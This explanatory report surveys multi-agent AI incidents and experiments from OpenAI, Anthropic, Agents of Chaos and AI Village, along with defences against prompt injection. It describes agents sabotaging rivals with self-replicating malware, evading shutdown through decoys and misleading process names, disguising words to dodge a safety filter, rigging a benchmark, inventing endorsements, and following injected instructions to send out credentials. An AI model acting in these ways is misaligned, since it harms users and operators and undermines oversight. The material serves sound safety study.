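OpenAI stopped the tests, removed Artifactory from the test environment, and shut down the research model. It now requires high-risk code from models to run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network restrictions. It is also writing rules on which warning signs staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between separate runs. New training is meant to teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. AISI is tightening internet access and adding monitoring that can block an action during a test. Its general security monitoring had detected the incident only after several days of activity.

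Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company replaced the affected logins, tightened controls on its servers and informed law enforcement. The company also changed its alert system so that serious alerts reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped the companies' own test environments and hacked other systems, which is different from what happened at AISI. By mid-October, the Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

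Since August, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. Some lawyers argue that the law doesn't cover internal tests because it exempts research. This matters especially for the Hugging Face attack, because the model behind most of it was never on sale.

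## Separate machines and one shared server: Anthropic's experiments on conflict and congestion

OpenAI's test agents used a shared server to help each other, but agents can also use one to wreck each other's work, or overload it when they all try to get the same thing at once. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with both problems. The agents ran on Claude models, and in several experiments each had its own virtual machine and interacted with the others only through a shared server, forum or code repository.

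### Three languages for one backend

In one experiment, Anthropic had three copies of the same Claude model convert a website's backend (the software that runs on its server) from Python to another language. Each copy worked from its own virtual machine, and the backend was on a fourth. Anthropic gave each agent a different target language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript, and did not tell the agents about each other. The agents had four hours, and Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model.

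The three tasks were incompatible, because an agent that installed its own version displaced someone else's. Whichever model they ran on, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, rather than following different instructions. They protected their own versions and sabotaged the rest. Some disabled other agents' accounts or wrote programs that kept shutting down those agents' software, and some disguised harmful code as another agent's work. Anthropic describes the sabotage as increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware.

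The conflict did not require an attacker. Each agent had a legitimate task and legitimate access to the fourth machine, where nobody had planted instructions or false data. No agent had to break out of its own sandbox either, so stronger isolation of the three virtual machines would not have prevented it. The agents did abuse their access once the conflict began, but it started because nobody had checked whether the three requests, each reasonable on its own, were compatible.

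If each agent had worked on a private copy of the fourth machine, it would have converted the backend undisturbed. Testing one agent at a time would therefore have shown only competent programming, although a tester could probably have brought out the aggression by simulating a rival. With private copies, the company would have ended up with three working backends and would still have had to decide which language it wanted.

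### How the conflicts ended

Some runs ended when one agent locked the others out of the server. In others, all but one of the agents gave up and refused to go on. Some ended in a truce that every agent accepted, and in the rest the conflict was still going on when time ran out.

With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled, and each model left dozens of conflicts unresolved. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually reached some kind of settlement within two hours.

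Agents reached truces when they realised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. In many of these runs, agents left apologies in text files or in the notes attached to code changes, removed their harmful code and asked for a person to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had itself behaved badly.

The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out, then restored their access and negotiated. Those runs count as truces, but on a live server the fighting could have interrupted service for customers. Anthropic concludes that more capable models do not necessarily coordinate better and can take forceful action sooner.

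Even a peaceful settlement could go against what the users had asked for. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language gave the fastest backend. In one, the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen as "metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, conceded gracefully and abandoned their instructions, so the agents had in effect chosen the company's programming language themselves.

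### A real conflict over a shared folder

Anthropic says the idea for the experiment came from behaviour it had observed in a real deployment, but gives no details. The source is probably a case in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, published two months earlier. Both documents use the phrase "turf war".

In one case at Anthropic, Mythos 5 agents were working independently on maths problems. A fault in the software that launched them sometimes put several in the same working folder, where they shared files, tools and a limit on requests to an outside service. Many agents shut down others they shared these with and tried to avoid being shut down themselves, for example by giving their programs misleading names or launching decoys.

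Some agents also wrongly assumed that a safety filter was stopping their programs because of certain words in their reasoning, so they started disguising their vocabulary. An agent that blames a filter has no reason to look for another agent to negotiate with, which may be why Anthropic mentions no truce in this case.

The real agents came into conflict because their separation had failed. Their goals were compatible, since one could solve its maths problem without spoiling another's. Giving each agent its own sandbox would have removed much of the cause, though they might still have competed over the request limit. This case therefore supports sandboxing each agent, while the experiment shows a conflict that sandboxes could not prevent.

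It is also the only such case that Anthropic found when it monitored most of its internal use of the model. The experiment compares how models behave once they have conflicting orders and control of the same server, but it does not measure how often models end up in that situation. It probably made escalation easier than it would be in most companies, where few programmers can disable a colleague's account and someone might answer an agent's request for help before the conflict gets worse.

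### Copies that choose alike

The agents on the backend clashed because their instructions differed, but agents with the same instructions can also clash because they make the same choices. In an early version of an experiment on building a computer game, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 gave the same name to their branch, a separate line of work in the code repository.

Anthropic saw agents make similar choices in other tasks too. When it asked a group of agents to create something impressive, over half chose to build either a program that draws images by simulating light or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents in a writing workshop could choose any subject, yet several in different runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

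Copies of a model differ only in what they have read while working and in the software around them. If one makes a bad decision, many others in the same situation will probably make it too, which affects any estimate of a fleet's risk. Anthropic expects agents to vary more in ordinary use, where they will have different histories and will not all run on Claude.

A later version of the game experiment gave up to 80 agents a virtual machine each, plus a shared forum and code repository, for 12 hours. The groups of 80 running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 code changes, respectively, but few reached the main version because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, mainly by staying out of each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked in the same files and still got most of their changes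 accepted. All the models produced poor games.

### How retries flood a queue

In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that asked for a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

Asking again is sensible for each agent. Suppose ten of the wholesaler's agents book vans through a service that accepts one booking a minute, chosen at random from the requests it receives. If each agent asks once a minute, each gets a tenth of the bookings on average. An agent's share is

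share = r / (r + s)

where r is the number of requests it sends and s is the number that all the others send. If one agent starts asking 60 times a minute, its share rises to 60/69, or 87%. When the other nine copy it, everyone is back to a tenth, but the service now has to handle 600 requests a minute instead of 10. It still accepts only one, or fewer if refusing the rest takes up its time. An agent that slows down on its own just loses its share to the others.

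An agent with its own booking service and vans would need to ask only once. This would cost far more than giving it a private copy of a database, because the vans would have to be duplicated as well as the records. It would be cheaper for a shared service to limit how many requests it considers from each agent, so that agents gain nothing by asking more often. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on rules, but warns that its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how cooperative the model is.

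### Nine agents and two servers

Agents can waste shared resources by underusing them as well as by overloading them. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, found that agents can crowd onto one server and leave another idle. In one test, 16 agents running OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna had one job each. They chose between a large server that could process six jobs per round and a small one that could process two, and they could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round.

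All 16 agents chose the large server first. It rejected ten of them, and all ten moved to the idle small server. That server took two, and the other eight went back to the large one. The same thing happened in all 12 groups. Each agent had made a reasonable choice from accurate information, but that information led them all to choose the same server. When the researchers hid the request counts, the rejected agents mostly tried the large server again, and the jobs finished sooner.

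The main experiment started with nine unfinished jobs and one round left. The large server had recovered from a failure, but the official status report still listed it as unavailable. The researchers told all nine agents that another agent had just used it successfully. If m agents then choose the large server and b choose the small one, the number of jobs completed is

C = min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

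If seven agents chose the large server and two chose the small one, they would complete eight jobs. When the agents ran on Claude Haiku 5.5, all nine chose the large server every time and completed six jobs. An agent that expected this would have done better to choose the small server, where it was sure of a place, because its chance on the large one was six in nine.

Agents that have identical information and cannot communicate can spread out only by chance. Their best strategy is for each to choose the large server with a probability of about 74%, which would complete 7.4 jobs on average. None of the five models tested, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, reached that average. Telling Haiku's agents that nine of them were competing made no difference.

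Giving each agent a different random number, with no explanation, raised GPT-6.1 Sol's average from 6 jobs to 7.25. When all nine agents received the same number, the average fell to 5.12. The overall share of agents choosing each server was almost the same in both cases, so the benefit came from differences between agents in the same group. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also improved, but Haiku used the numbers only when given a rule that assigned a server to each one. Network software has long used a related method, in which each device waits a random time before retrying.

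Crowding is harmless when there is enough capacity. Ezaki and colleagues repeated the test with six jobs instead of nine, and again with a second round. Haiku's agents still all chose the large server, but no work was lost. A fleet of agents might therefore run for months without trouble until demand rises or a server fails.

### Matching prices through a public board

Agents can also coordinate by reading what others have posted. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price, and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

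Agents that can read each other's entries can therefore still coordinate after an operator switches off messages between them. Matching a visible price doesn't prove a secret agreement, since human shopkeepers do it too, but if it stops competition, customers pay more either way. If each agent had seen only its own listings, it would have had no other price to match, though copies of one model might still have settled on the same price independently.

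### One agent for everyone or one each

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, studied a less hostile situation, in which several people each send an agent to use the same limited resource. It compared a coordinator, a single agent acting for every user, with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The agents could message each other in only some of the teams.

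The 77 scenarios covered four settings. Researchers shared an overnight budget of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. Programmers tried to get their changes into a code repository before a deadline. Patients needed urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. Groups arranged a joint meal or trip.

The coordinator did better in all four settings. The table shows average results in the first three for two of the five models. The figures for tokens and code are the value of the completed work as a percentage of the best possible value. Those for the clinic are the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs. The teams in the table could exchange messages.

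| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Code repository | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the joint meals and trips, one user made a particular request, such as to eat early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

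A team sharing a token budget can fail when each agent leaves things alone. In one scenario, four researchers had jobs that needed a total of 288 million tokens, but the budget was 100 million. All the jobs started automatically, so if nobody cancelled any, the budget would run out about a third of the way through, with nothing finished. One researcher had said that Friday would be fine for her job, but only her own agent received that message. The coordinator received all four requests.

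Agents were also less likely to act in larger teams. As teams that could exchange messages grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Teams that could not exchange messages achieved only 7% of the possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

GPT and Qwen agents interfered too much. The system let anyone cancel anyone's job, and these agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Opus 5 never did this. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a good group result could hide the harm to a user whose job was cancelled.

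Private copies are a less useful comparison here because they would remove the shortage by giving each researcher a full budget. Using a coordinator keeps the shortage and changes only how many agents deal with it and what each one knows. The results therefore suggest that dividing the work among agents caused much of the loss.

Lack of information only partly explained the failures. In some clinic scenarios, the facts about a patient's condition arrived over several calls, sometimes to different agents. In those scenarios, at least one agent had all the facts by the end for 80% of the patients whom Opus 5 teams failed to book in time. Opus 5 agents often booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment, while Sonnet 5 agents tended to offer alternatives such as a waiting list. Messages between agents did not reliably help. Opus 5 teams successfully booked 81% of patients without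 messages and 70% with them, perhaps because every agent could already read the clinic's shared notes.

### Different fixes for different settings

For the token budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead, an agent with no jobs of its own that directed the others. This helped at every team size. When the lead was told to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers had told the coordinator only to do its best for everyone.

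In the code repository, teams reached 97% of the possible value once they knew which changes mattered most and which to drop. They could do about as well without a lead. In the clinic, the most effective instructions were to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from any caller and finish booking before ending the call. With these instructions, success rose from 71% to 95% with Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% with Sonnet 5. Both results were better than the coordinators' results without those instructions.

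Having a lead made almost no difference for joint meals and trips. The user's request nearly always went to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had seen it before ordering in only 47–67% of cases. The researchers changed the ordering system so that agents had to read their messages before checking out. When they reran scenarios that teams had failed, 73% succeeded with Opus 5 and 62% with Sonnet 5. Without the change, 46% and 30% of reruns succeeded, so chance accounts for a good part of the recovery.

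Paliskara and colleagues plan to release 74 of the scenarios as a benchmark called MAMUBench, leaving out the three that take place in the code repository. Running the benchmark will be expensive, since one pass with teams of Opus 5 agents processes about 3.4 billion tokens.

The scenarios exaggerate some problems, because the researchers designed them so that users' requests would conflict, and many real computing clusters would not let one user cancel another's work. But people already share clusters, code repositories and group food orders, and increasingly use them through agents. A team lead is easiest to arrange when all the agents belong to one organisation. Agents booking appointments for different patients have no common employer to appoint a lead, though the clinic could still build rules into its booking system, as the researchers did with checkout.

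## Shared mail, chat and documents: Agents of Chaos, AI Village and an episode at Anthropic

In these experiments, the agents had fixed tasks and no outsider tried to mislead them. A personal assistant's tasks are less fixed, since it answers whoever writes to it and often decides what to pass on. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six such assistants with real email accounts and invited 20 AI researchers to use, trick or break them. AI Village, a project that has run for more than a year, gives a larger group of agents open-ended goals such as raising money for charity.

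### Six assistants on two chat servers

Each agent in *Agents of Chaos* ran on OpenClaw in its own cloud-hosted virtual machine, so it could not access the researchers' computers. Inside that machine, it could run any command and edit any file, including its own memory and instructions. The project's website (Shapira, 2026) dates the set-up to 28 January 2026 and the live test to 2–17 February.

The agents had separate files and email accounts, but they could email anyone. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and shared one Discord server. Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another. The agents could also use public sites such as GitHub and Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

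OpenClaw's security advice is to keep strangers out of an agent's chat channels, because the software is not meant for several users. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge in a later version of their paper that they did not follow this advice. Their results therefore provide little evidence about OpenClaw used as intended. But people do put agents in chats with several users, as in the group-chat products that Patlan and colleagues attacked.

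Most of the 16 case studies concern one agent and the people who wrote to it. In the others, a message from one agent reached another agent or could have.

### A rulebook that an outsider could edit

On 11 February, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a constitution for its Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the document was on GitHub, where the researcher could keep editing it. The researcher added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in certain ways. One holiday required Ash to make other agents shut down, so Ash sent Flux manipulative emails. It also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned. Then, without being told to, it sent Jarvis the link and explained what the constitution was for.

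Shapira and colleagues conclude that this extended the attacker's control to a second agent. That goes further than their evidence, because they do not report that Jarvis obeyed the document or that Flux shut down.

If each agent had used private copies of the mail and chat systems, Flux would not have received the emails and Jarvis would not have received the link. Ash would still have followed the constitution, because a person wrote the malicious parts and Ash read them directly. Ash's obedience was a single-agent failure, but the shared systems exposed Flux and Jarvis to it.

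According to the original paper, Ash readily complied, but the later version reports that Ash refused about half the time. After each refusal, the researcher reworded the rule, sometimes using Ash's reasons for refusing, and Ash eventually complied in every case.

A day earlier, Ash had resisted a more obvious attack. Another researcher asked it to post a fake system announcement on Moltbook, with hidden instructions meant to spread among the agents that read it, much like the text in Morris II and Prompt Infection. Ash decoded the instructions, recognised an attempt to steal data and refused. It also refused when the instructions came in an image, and dismissed more than 14 variations of fake administrator commands. The constitution looked nothing like an attack, and Ash had helped to write it. The filters that Dash and colleagues tested had the same weakness.

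### False alarms and a false accusation

On 19 February, after the main test had ended, Shapira changed a Discord display name to impersonate Ash's owner. Shapira told Ash that a certain person was a violent threat and asked it to warn everyone it could. Ash emailed its whole contact list and others who weren't on it. It also tried to post the warning on Moltbook, but the site had suspended its account for an unrelated reason. Within minutes, several study participants wrote to Shapira about the message.

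The aim was to find out whether agents spread judgements about people to other agents. Ash did try, and according to the title of one published log, it contacted at least 52 agents. But Shapira and colleagues describe reactions only from people, so it is unclear whether any agent believed the accusation. Private copies of the mail system would have kept the message from reaching anyone else, but Ash would still have been fooled by the impersonation.

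In another case, an agent outside the study does seem to have reacted to a post by Ash. Shapira had emailed Ash a made-up password, asked it to keep the secret and then asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its mail program instead, which left the email on the provider's server. The next day, at its owner's request, Ash wrote about the episode on Moltbook. Acquaintances then told the researchers that another agent had put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing a password.

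The accusation was wrong, since Shapira had volunteered the password and asked for the deletion. It probably came from the Moltbook post, and if so, a private copy of Moltbook would have prevented it. The accusation seems to have had no further consequences, but a company that screened outside agents by reputation might have turned Ash away because of that list.

### Two agents that kept each other talking

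The researchers also tried to trap two agents, Ash and Flux, in an endless conversation. One researcher told them to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a further question. According to the original version of the paper, the exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. In the later version, which links to the logs, it lasts about an hour and ends when the agents switch off the scheduled jobs that kept it going.

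This correction makes the episode much less alarming. The agents wasted some effort and designed an unrequested protocol for coordinating agents, but they stopped without help. If each agent had had a private copy of the chat, neither would have had a message to answer.

In an earlier attempt, Ash contacted Flux to compare notes, and Flux began to mistake its own messages for those of a second Flux. It posted its source code in the channel to compare itself with this supposed twin. Ash worked out what was happening but did not intervene, and Flux recovered after about six minutes.

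Shapira and colleagues call this a failure with no single-agent equivalent. That is doubtful, because a private copy of the channel would still have contained Flux's own messages. Ash's message started the conversation, but Flux might have become just as confused while talking to a person.

### Warnings and lessons between Doug and Mira

Doug and Mira, two agents owned by a researcher called Andy, provide the best examples of agents helping each other. On 3 February, Shapira separately asked each agent to move a file and show what was in its folders. Doug refused and Mira complied. When Andy reminded them to check their email, both posted summaries of their recent work in a joint channel. Doug read Mira's summary and warned her that Shapira was using the same trick on both. Mira agreed and promised to refuse such requests in future.

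Mira's compliance was a failure by a single agent. It would have happened in a private chat too, but the warning would not have. In this case, sharing a chat made the agents safer, at least for a while. But the researchers later searched Mira's memory files and found no record of the new policy, so Mira may have forgotten it by the next session.

Mira had also asked Andy for guidance, but it changed its policy on Doug's advice without waiting for an answer, and the advice happened to be right. In the attack on Hugging Face, an agent was just as willing to follow a peer, whose message was "GO". Shapira and colleagues ask whether agents should have this much influence over each other, and whether an owner should have to approve such changes.

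At the researchers' request, Doug also taught Mira how to download research papers, which Doug had learned to do with some human help. Doug's first instructions failed because Mira's machine had no browser and the website flagged it as a possible automated visitor. Doug then suggested another address for the same site, which worked, and explained how to install a browser. If the chats had been private, Mira would have had to work this out alone. An agent could pass on a way past a company's own restrictions in the same manner, as the agents on OpenAI's package server did.

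Agreement between the two agents was less reassuring than it looked. Gabriele Sarti, one of the researchers, emailed both agents claiming to be Andy and warning that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord account. Both recognised a trick and refused to cooperate. They then asked Andy's Discord account whether it was genuine, and it confirmed that it was. One agent congratulated the other on "good redundancy", although they had checked with the same account that the email said was compromised.

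An impostor in control of that account would have given the same answer. The two agents ran on the same model and relied on the same evidence, so the second opinion added little. Private chats would not have changed the outcome, because each agent had already refused, but they might have left the agents less confident.

### What 16 cases can establish

Shapira and colleagues wanted to find out which failures were possible, and one clear example is enough to show that a failure is possible. The ten security breaches in two weeks don't show how often such failures happen, because the researchers set out to cause them and could try again when an attempt did not work. Several had failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one succeeded, and the paper does not list every unsuccessful attempt.

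The group was also too small for comparisons between agents. Ash alone appears in half of the cases. Doug and Mira did better than the Kimi agents in the episodes that involved other agents, but they had a different model, owner and chat server, and faced different attacks. Any of these differences could explain the result.

There was no control group of agents working without shared mail or chat. The judgements here about private copies therefore rest on tracing each message from sender to reader, and nobody has tested them by rerunning the episodes. Tracing is fairly reliable where the route is simple, as with Ash's emails to Flux. It is harder to say whether Flux would have become confused without Ash.

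### An invented contact list in AI Village

AI Village offers a longer record, and its agents made many of their mistakes without being provoked. AI Digest, which tracks what AI systems can do, started the project with four agents working two hours a day. It has since grown to 27 agents working eight hours a day, according to Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. The agents run on models from several companies. Each has its own virtual computer and memory file, but they share a group chat and also communicate by email and Google Docs.

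In one project, the agents were organising an event when o3, an OpenAI model, falsely claimed that a contact list of 93 people existed. Carrigan, in *Why we need a machine sociology #4*, quotes the AI Village team's explanation that the agents were so quick to agree with each other that they all came to believe in the list. They wasted more than eight hours on it.

Kozobarich describes what may be the same episode, in which agents spent a day looking for a document that one or more of them had imagined. When people told them it did not exist, the agents treated the correction as gaslighting. They took the logs of their search and discussions as evidence that the document was real. An agent later wrote a history of the Village that praised the group because it "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements." An agent that relied on this history would learn the wrong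 lesson, but Kozobarich also found that the agents rarely go back to the records they write.

If o3 had been working in a private copy of the chat and documents, it could still have hallucinated a contact list and searched for it, but the other agents would have had no reason to join the search.

The agents' memory system makes such errors hard to remove. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file. It condenses the file when the file gets too long. Within a session, an agent that notices a contradiction can check its log of actions. After several rounds of condensing, the file may contain only the conclusion, without the doubts that once went with it. If other agents have written the same conclusion into their own files, correcting one file will not be enough.

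Kozobarich calls the Village a field site, not a controlled experiment. The goals change every one to three weeks, staff step in when agents get stuck, and the group has grown nearly sevenfold. Nobody can calculate from this how often false claims spread, and people are more likely to write about chaotic days than uneventful ones. But an experiment that Kozobarich cites supports the general explanation. In it, agents discussed facts in a group where other agents supplied persuasive but false evidence. When tested afterwards, the misled agents had adopted the false claims as memories.

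### A rejection that became an endorsement

During a project on global poverty, the Village agents built an online tool for checking whether someone qualifies for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automatic rejection. The agents treated this reply as proof that the tool was useful and wrote into memory that all later emails should mention it. By the end, they were telling other organisations that Heifer's teams used the tool to check more than 100 million people.

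AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that several Claude models made up endorsements or user numbers. GPT-5 sent only seven emails, but it misrepresented Heifer's reply in a similar way. Gemini 2.5 Pro also sent seven emails, and they were truthful. Before inventing some figures, one agent reasoned that growth numbers would show the tool's relevance.

Private copies of the chat and documents might have kept the claim about Heifer from passing between agents, but an agent could still have invented figures for its own emails. A developer could have discovered that problem by testing the agent alone. Gemini's emails suggest that the choice of model mattered as much as the sharing.

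According to a timeline by AI Digest, agents once spent hours struggling with a shared Google Drive folder that several of them could not open. A staff member therefore told them to stop writing documents and use the chat and their memories instead. This would have done little to prevent another imaginary contact list, because a false claim can spread just as easily in a chat.

### A correction that did not last

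Agents in the Village correct each other, but a confident denial can undo the correction. In one project, they built a computer game together while each secretly rolled a virtual die every day. Any agent that rolled a one had to add a reference to an egg to the game's code without the others noticing. Tekofsky reports in *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* that only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 deceived the group, each on its second try.

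Sonnet 4.5 once gave itself away by mentioning in a progress report that it was a saboteur. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed at once and told the others. Sonnet denied it, and when Opus 4.6 produced the log with the time of the message, Sonnet insisted that the others had confused its private memory with the public chat. Some agents could not find the message and began to doubt that it existed. In the end, Opus 4.5 apologised for spreading unverified information, although it was correct and the evidence was in the chat.

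The group also punished innocent agents. DeepSeek mistook uneven spacing in GPT-5's code for a secret egg message, and the agents voted GPT-5 out. They voted out another agent, Claude Code, after a technical fault. Staff explained the next day that the fault was real, but the agents let the vote stand. One recorded in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues."

These false accusations could not have spread without a shared chat, but Opus 4.5 also needed it to expose Sonnet. The game's rules made suspicion reasonable, so agents in an ordinary office might be slower to accuse each other. The denial is more worrying because it succeeded even though every agent could have checked the timestamped log that contradicted it.

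### An attack prompt in Slack

People can also expose agents to dangerous text while trying to protect them. In February 2026, Anthropic ran a phishing exercise on its own staff. A researcher emailed an employee a prompt for Claude Code and asked for help running it. Most of the prompt looked routine, but one step was to send the employee's cloud login details to an outside address. The trick worked on the employee, and Claude sent the details in 24 of 25 repeat runs.

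Staff then posted the working prompt in the company's Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack. Any of those agents might come across the prompt and follow it. Anthropic marked the thread with a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that staff can watch for elsewhere. The company does not report that any agent picked up the prompt.

A canary string can reveal that an agent has picked up the text, but cannot prevent the agent from picking it up. An agent that followed the prompt without repeating the string might go unnoticed, depending on what staff were monitoring. Private copies of Slack would not have helped, because a person posted the prompt and it would have appeared in every copy. It would have been safer to describe the attack in Slack and keep the working version where agents could not read it.

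Something similar happened when *Agents of Chaos* was finished. Shapira emailed the paper to Doug and Mira as an attachment and asked them to turn it into a website. The paper describes the tricks that had worked on Doug, Mira and Ash. Chris Wendler, Ash's owner, gave the job to Claude Code instead, along with the raw logs of five agents, so another agent read the original attacks.

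## Protecting a shared database: a run of 1,000 agents and rules on data flow

Slack and Google Docs began as tools for people, and agents started using them later. An operator can also build a shared system for agents from the start, with checks on what they do in it. Anthropic did this for a team of 1,000 agents that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

### A thousand sandboxes and one database

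Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof takes 129 pages. Before a computer can check every step, someone has to rewrite the proof in a language such as Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) announced the first complete version in September, after 11 days of work that produced 13 million lines of Lean. Dozens of agents kept track of the project through Prove2Me, a platform that showed which statements were ready to work on. Early attempts without it failed because the agents lost track of each other's work.

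*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng, Najt and colleagues, 2026) describes how a much larger team reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the work. The agents produced a third as many tokens as the September team and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. They had a head start, because Anthropic gave them the main definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 smaller results from the earlier proof. Anthropic calls the run a toy experiment.

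The agents had to prove the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it, 60 statements in all. A lead agent had instructions to split up the problem and assign the parts to 999 helpers.

Each agent had a sandbox on its own small virtual machine, with no internet access. When agents shared a single machine, Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of its 100-agent runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Separate sandboxes are a good remedy for these failures.

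Each sandbox came with Lean and its mathematics library, so the agents did not need a package server like the one OpenAI's agents turned into a message board. Each sandbox connected only to a gateway, a program outside the sandbox that called the Claude model and passed requests to two shared systems, a Postgres database and a Git repository. The agents used the database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work. Each agent had its own branch in the repository and submitted finished proofs to the main version.

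If each agent had worked on private copies of the database and the repository, it would have faced all 60 statements alone. The run depended on sharing, so Anthropic needed safeguards that still allowed it.

### Checks on commands, actions and proofs

Anthropic added three kinds of checks to the sandboxes, reasoning that no single layer of defence can contain a team of agents. A classifier examined every shell command and file edit before it ran. A separate monitor reviewed each of the team's actions offline, and a grader checked the proofs that agents submitted to the main version.

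Figures for Claude Code give a rough idea of how accurate a check on commands can be. The classifier in its automatic mode blocked about 0.4% of harmless commands and let through about 17% of overeager actions, according to the news site Forkast. The rates may have been quite different in the Fermat run, where the agents had a narrower task. But even a 0.4% rate of false alarms adds up in a large fleet. If 1,000 agents each issued 500 harmless commands, 2,000 of them would be blocked.

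Notes are harder to check than commands. Suppose an agent saves a note that an approach to a lemma does not work. The command that saves it looks the same whether the note is right or wrong, and saving notes is what the database is for. Someone reviewing the whole team's actions could connect the note with what other agents did after reading it, but only once those agents had acted. OpenAI's test agents filled their message board within hours, so a slow review can miss a lot.

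### Why a false note could not produce a false theorem

Lean checks by computer that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones, so readers don't have to trust the author, whether that is a careful mathematician or a confused agent. Lean lets an author leave a gap with a placeholder and continue, but a program can find those gaps. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the September proof had none and relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

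A person still has to check that the formal statement means what it should, since an agent could correctly prove an easier statement instead. Anthropic fixed the 60 statements in advance, which gave the agents less room to do that.

Lean can't check whether an approach is hopeless, whether a helper is still working on the task it claimed, or whether a problem deserves 50 more agents. If a false note steered the team away from the only workable route, the proof might arrive late or not at all, but it would not be wrong, because the agents' proofs still had to pass the grader. A claim that a task is finished is partly checkable, since another agent can look for the proof in the repository.

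The 1,000 agents had a benign task, no reported outside attacker, and no internet pages or strangers' emails to read. A wholesaler's customer database, by contrast, takes in strangers' text all day. It also has no equivalent of the Lean proof checker, because no program can prove from a customer's email that the customer is owed a refund. But the wholesaler can record where each entry came from and limit what agents may do in response to it.

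### Limits on agents that have read a stranger's text

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can guarantee this, so they propose six designs that each give up some flexibility.

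Some of the designs commit the agent to a set of actions before it reads anything untrusted. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss. The assistant first plans to read the calendar and email the boss, and then has to stick to that plan. An instruction hidden in the calendar can't add another recipient, but it can change what the email says. In a more elaborate version, the agent writes a short program instead of a list of steps. In the strictest version, the model only chooses from a fixed set of actions and never sees their results.

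Other designs separate the model that reads from the model that acts. To collect a month's invoices, a system can have a separate model read each file and answer only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can still make its model count it as an invoice, but it can't affect how the system treats the other files.

Willison proposed a more general version with two models. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. It saves its answer under a placeholder name, and a privileged model with tools can pass the placeholder along without seeing the answer. Ordinary software replaces the placeholder with the answer at the last moment.

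The remaining design deletes text that the agent no longer needs. If a customer asks for a car quote and slips in a demand for a large discount, the system turns the request into a database query and then removes the customer's message before the model writes its reply.

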